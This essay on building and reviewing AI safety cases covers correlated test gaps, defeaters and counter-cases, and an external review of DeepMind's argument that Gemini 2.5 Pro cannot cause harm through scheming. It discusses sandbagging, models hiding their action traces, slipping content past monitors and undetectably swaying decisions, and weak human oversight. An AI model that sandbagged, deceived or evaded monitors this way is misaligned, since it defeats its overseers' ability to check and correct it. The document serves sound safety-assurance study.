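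Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent in this sense. That figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because it covers only incidents that eventually became public, and one of Bajaj's six classes of failure counts as silent by definition. It is more useful to distinguish failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would reveal if someone ran it. E is the second kind, because a Polish speaker could recognise a wrong answer in Polish.

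A safety case also makes a false claim if it treats the failure rate in targeted tests as prevalence. In the earlier email log, the agent failed 41 of 500 tests, 40 of them on emails that the filter had flagged. If the company repaired only those 40 failures, the failure rate in its tests would fall from 8.2% to 0.2%. The estimated rate for the whole log would fall only from 1.45% to 0.95%, because most of the estimated failures were on routine emails. A safety case that reported only the test rates would suggest a fortyfold improvement, when the estimated failure rate for the whole log had fallen by about a third.

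### Two test suites with the same gap

Companies often support an important claim with two sets of tests. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary arguments, in which each piece of evidence covers part of the claim, from alternative arguments, in which each piece supports the claim independently. Presenting two sets of tests as independent support is dangerous when both have the same gap.

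Suppose that each of two suites misses 10% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws escape both. But suppose 8% of flaws lie outside both suites, for example because both use only English emails. Each suite then misses another 2% of its own, and the share that escapes both is

0.08 + 0.92 × (0.02/0.92)² ≈ 8%

For a flaw that has a 5% chance of existing, a clean result from one test suite reduces the chance to about 0.5%. A clean result from a second, independent suite would reduce it to about 0.05%, but one from a suite with the same gap would reduce it only to about 0.4%. If the company treated two suites with the same gap as independent, it would leave eight times as many flaws undetected as it claimed.

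*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates confidence from independent sources of evidence and averages it across dependent ones. Averaging two equally confident results gives no more confidence than either alone, which is roughly right when the sources are dependent.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a formula that implies the same thing. A second result adds the most support for a claim when it would be surprising given the first result alone, but expected if the claim were true. Someone who has seen a model pass one English-only suite would not be surprised to see it pass another. Before running a second suite, the company can check for this problem by asking which flaws the second suite could detect that the first could not.

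### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The same problem appears in a real safety case, at a much higher level of risk. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

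In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report an outside review of this argument. They are from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. Some had not worked on safety cases before.

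The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then modelled the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, and checked the case's logic and evidence. Their model of a deployed AI had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. They found that DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of these, the language model.

They presented their main objections as three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion, which is weaker than claiming that the system is dangerous.

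- DeepMind relied too much on evaluations. The tests were narrow, and DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The reviewers also argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance for such a critical decision.
- DeepMind relied too much on human oversight without describing who would review the model's work or how they would intervene. An AI can act faster than employees can, and produce more output than people can check.
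- DeepMind assured only the product. The reviewers wanted evidence about the organisation as well, such as how it controls updates, protects its tests from tampering and resists commercial pressure.

A safety case can include many tests that all miss the same thing. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Each test also ran within a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up in a model's memory over several sessions.

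The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to hide the traces of its actions, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. In a third, the model could have failed because of poor planning instead of poor stealth. The other two gave weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, a test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

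Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness, but weak support for the claim that it lacks those abilities in deployment. The second claim also depends on the unstated claim that the tests cover the ways those abilities could appear in deployment.

Some of the reviewers' objections are weaker. To challenge the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, they cite a faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they count against DeepMind's broadly worded top claim more than against its argument about scheming.

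The reviewers also judged the case by the standards of *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a method that one of them helped create. Some of their complaints, such as those about departures from the recommended notation, will matter only to readers who accept that method.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, though it clarified its top claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. Its most obvious defence would be that the case was exploratory research. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a decision to deploy the model, and they judged it by the standards for such a decision. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and evaluations, which made the review possible.

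### Why developers need opponents

Barrett, Fox and colleagues' 2025 work on confidence in safety cases explains how capable developers can overlook such gaps. It describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning. A developer sets out to show that a system is safe, instead of asking whether it is, and so may notice favourable evidence more readily. For example, it might choose test tasks that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability. The invented company could do the same without dishonesty by writing requests like the ones its engineers had in mind when they built the agent.

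Their remedy is a deliberate search for defeaters, which come in three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. If the agent deleted a paid order during the pilot, this would rebut the claim that it is unlikely to damage the database.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The scorers may have passed wrong answers in a language that they could not read.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. If the company's own testers wrote all 621 requests for D, the results may be correct and still show little about customers' requests.

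The search should go through several rounds, with the team that wrote the case attacking it first, then experts from elsewhere in the organisation, then outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett, Fox and colleagues call this the dialectical method and compare it to a trial, where the biases of the defence and prosecution are meant to offset each other. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the finding partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

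That is one anecdote. Opposing biases offset each other only where both sides can see the problem, and critics who read only English could not see the problem with E. A trial also has a judge, while a company that reviews its own case usually decides for itself which objections it has answered.

Experts disagree about whether a good answer to a defeater should raise confidence in a safety case or only restore it to its earlier level. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave the question open, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also notes differing views. I think the answer should raise confidence only if the critic had a real chance of finding a flaw. For the same reason, a clean test result should raise confidence more when the test was more likely to find one.

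Small doubts about each part of a safety case add up to a larger doubt about the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts of a safety case fragment to reach 95% overall. If the invented company were 95% sure of each of its four risk claims and two coverage claims, and all six were independent, it could be only about 74% sure of the top claim. Many practitioners distrust such figures. Of 19 whose interviews the paper cites, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. The figures may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same case.

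Answering defeaters takes time too, so a company has to choose which to tackle first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest weighing how much each would damage the case, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is much the same as ranking tests by value per dollar. The team used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to estimate the likelihoods. The worry that evaluators might bias tasks under pressure received an estimate of 66%. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

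### Publishing what was not tested

The simplest remedy is for the company to publish what it did not test and why. The reviewers ask developers for much of this, including a hazard log with an argument that it is complete, an assessment of the remaining risk, and a list of changes that would invalidate the case.

A record of known omissions would not include E, because nobody thought of it, so it is better to also record what the tests had in common. The company might write that three employees wrote the tests, that all of them were in English, and that each used a single email. A support worker who speaks Polish could then immediately spot the gap that the people who wrote the record had missed. Similarly, the reviewers could see that nine of DeepMind's tests were alike, but only because DeepMind had published the details of the tests as well as the count.

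Disclosing a gap does not show how much it matters. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed, but the reviewers objected that it had neither estimated those ten risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The company should therefore add to each entry in its record how much harm the gap could hide and who accepted the risk.

A public list of untested areas could also help fraudsters. The reviewers accept that developers may need to restrict sensitive details, but ask them to state that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The company could block attachments in other languages before publishing that it had not tested them.

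The company also depends on what its supplier discloses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robotics firm deciding whether to deploy an AI coding agent. It found that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, on which they could build their own, but that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one. The paper also recommends that whoever approves a deployment state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

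### Counter-cases and independent tests

Writing a counter-case requires reviewers to connect their doubts into an argument, which is harder to dismiss than a list of complaints. For the invented company, reviewers might point out that the agent was tested only in English and conclude that the company has not justified launching it for all its customers. The company could respond by running tests, changing the deployment or disputing the argument.

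The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can write substantial counter-cases from published material. It does not show how many of their concerns were correct, or whether spending the four person-months differently would have found more. The reviewers report that many of the points they later developed were already in the combined notes from their first separate readings. People with more experience in AI, evaluations and safety work noticed clearly more. A shop could therefore get a good share of the benefit by asking a few suitably experienced people to read its case separately for an afternoon.

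The DeepMind reviewers read the safety case but relied on DeepMind's own test results instead of testing the system themselves. Several developers are now working on outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind is also piloting "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as a way to build trust in proprietary benchmarks.

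Such efforts help more or less with coverage depending on who chooses the tests. If outsiders rerun the company's own suite, they may catch scoring errors, but the 8% of flaws outside the suite will stay hidden. If they choose their own tests and avoid the shared gap, the share of flaws that escapes both suites could fall to about 1%. The earlier advice to let outsiders list the risks before they see the company's list therefore also applies to choosing tests.

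### Narrower claims

A company can also narrow its safety claim to what its arguments cover. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but most of the paper concerned harm through scheming in internal use. The reviewers recommend either limiting the claim to scheming in internal use or adding arguments for the other routes to harm.

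Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between how strong a claim is and how confident a developer can be in it. After 1,000 clean tests, the invented company could be only about 34% confident that its agent has none of the four flaws. It could more easily defend the claim that the chance of flaw D is below 3%, if its original guesses were sound and its tests covered the ways D could happen.

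Narrowing a claim protects customers only if the company narrows the deployment as well. If it claims only that the agent handles English emails safely but still lets it answer Polish ones, the safety case becomes more accurate while the risk stays the same. If the company sends Polish emails to staff instead, E no longer threatens the top claim, as long as the language filter works. Testing that filter may be much easier than testing the agent in every language a customer might use.

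Claims should also expire. DeepMind's case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers object that this limit was not tied to anything measurable, and that developers want to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, because they make a model more useful. The company deploying the model could instead state that its case lapses when the supplier changes the model, someone adds a tool, or the share of emails with attachments doubles.

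### Failures that nobody can list

A sceptic could object that all these remedies depend on someone thinking of the gap, and that no list of unknown failures can be complete. This objection is stronger for AI than for older technology. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on engineers having analysed all the hazards of a system built to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. They conclude that safety cases for AI should change continually in response to what evaluators discover.

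Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that a developer that cannot foresee a hazard also cannot be sure that monitoring after launch, the usual answer, will detect it. It can also hardly estimate the risk of missing a hazard it cannot describe. The researchers suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, though they do not work out how to argue that a system is resilient enough.

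Given the objection, the invented company can't claim that the agent has no serious flaws, but it can support weaker claims without a complete list. For example, if a random reserve of 150 emails produced no failures, that would support a claim that the overall failure rate is below about 2%, whatever the causes, though rare disasters and new attacks would still be possible.

Limits on damage can protect against some failures that nobody listed or tested. Suppose frequent backups would reduce the harm from a destructive database change from $10 million to $500,000. After 621 clean tests, D's expected loss would fall from $275,000 to about $14,000, and the backups would also help against unlisted causes of database damage. A daily cap on refunds would limit the losses from tricks that no tester had tried. The company would still have to test that the backups restore properly and that the agent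 cannot delete them or raise the cap.

Leaks of customers' data are harder to limit in this way, because the company cannot take back what a stranger has already read. It can restrict the agent to the records of the customer who is writing, which blocks many ways data could leak, including some that nobody has thought of. Where the agent needs wider access, the claim about B still depends on how well the company's tests covered the possible leaks.
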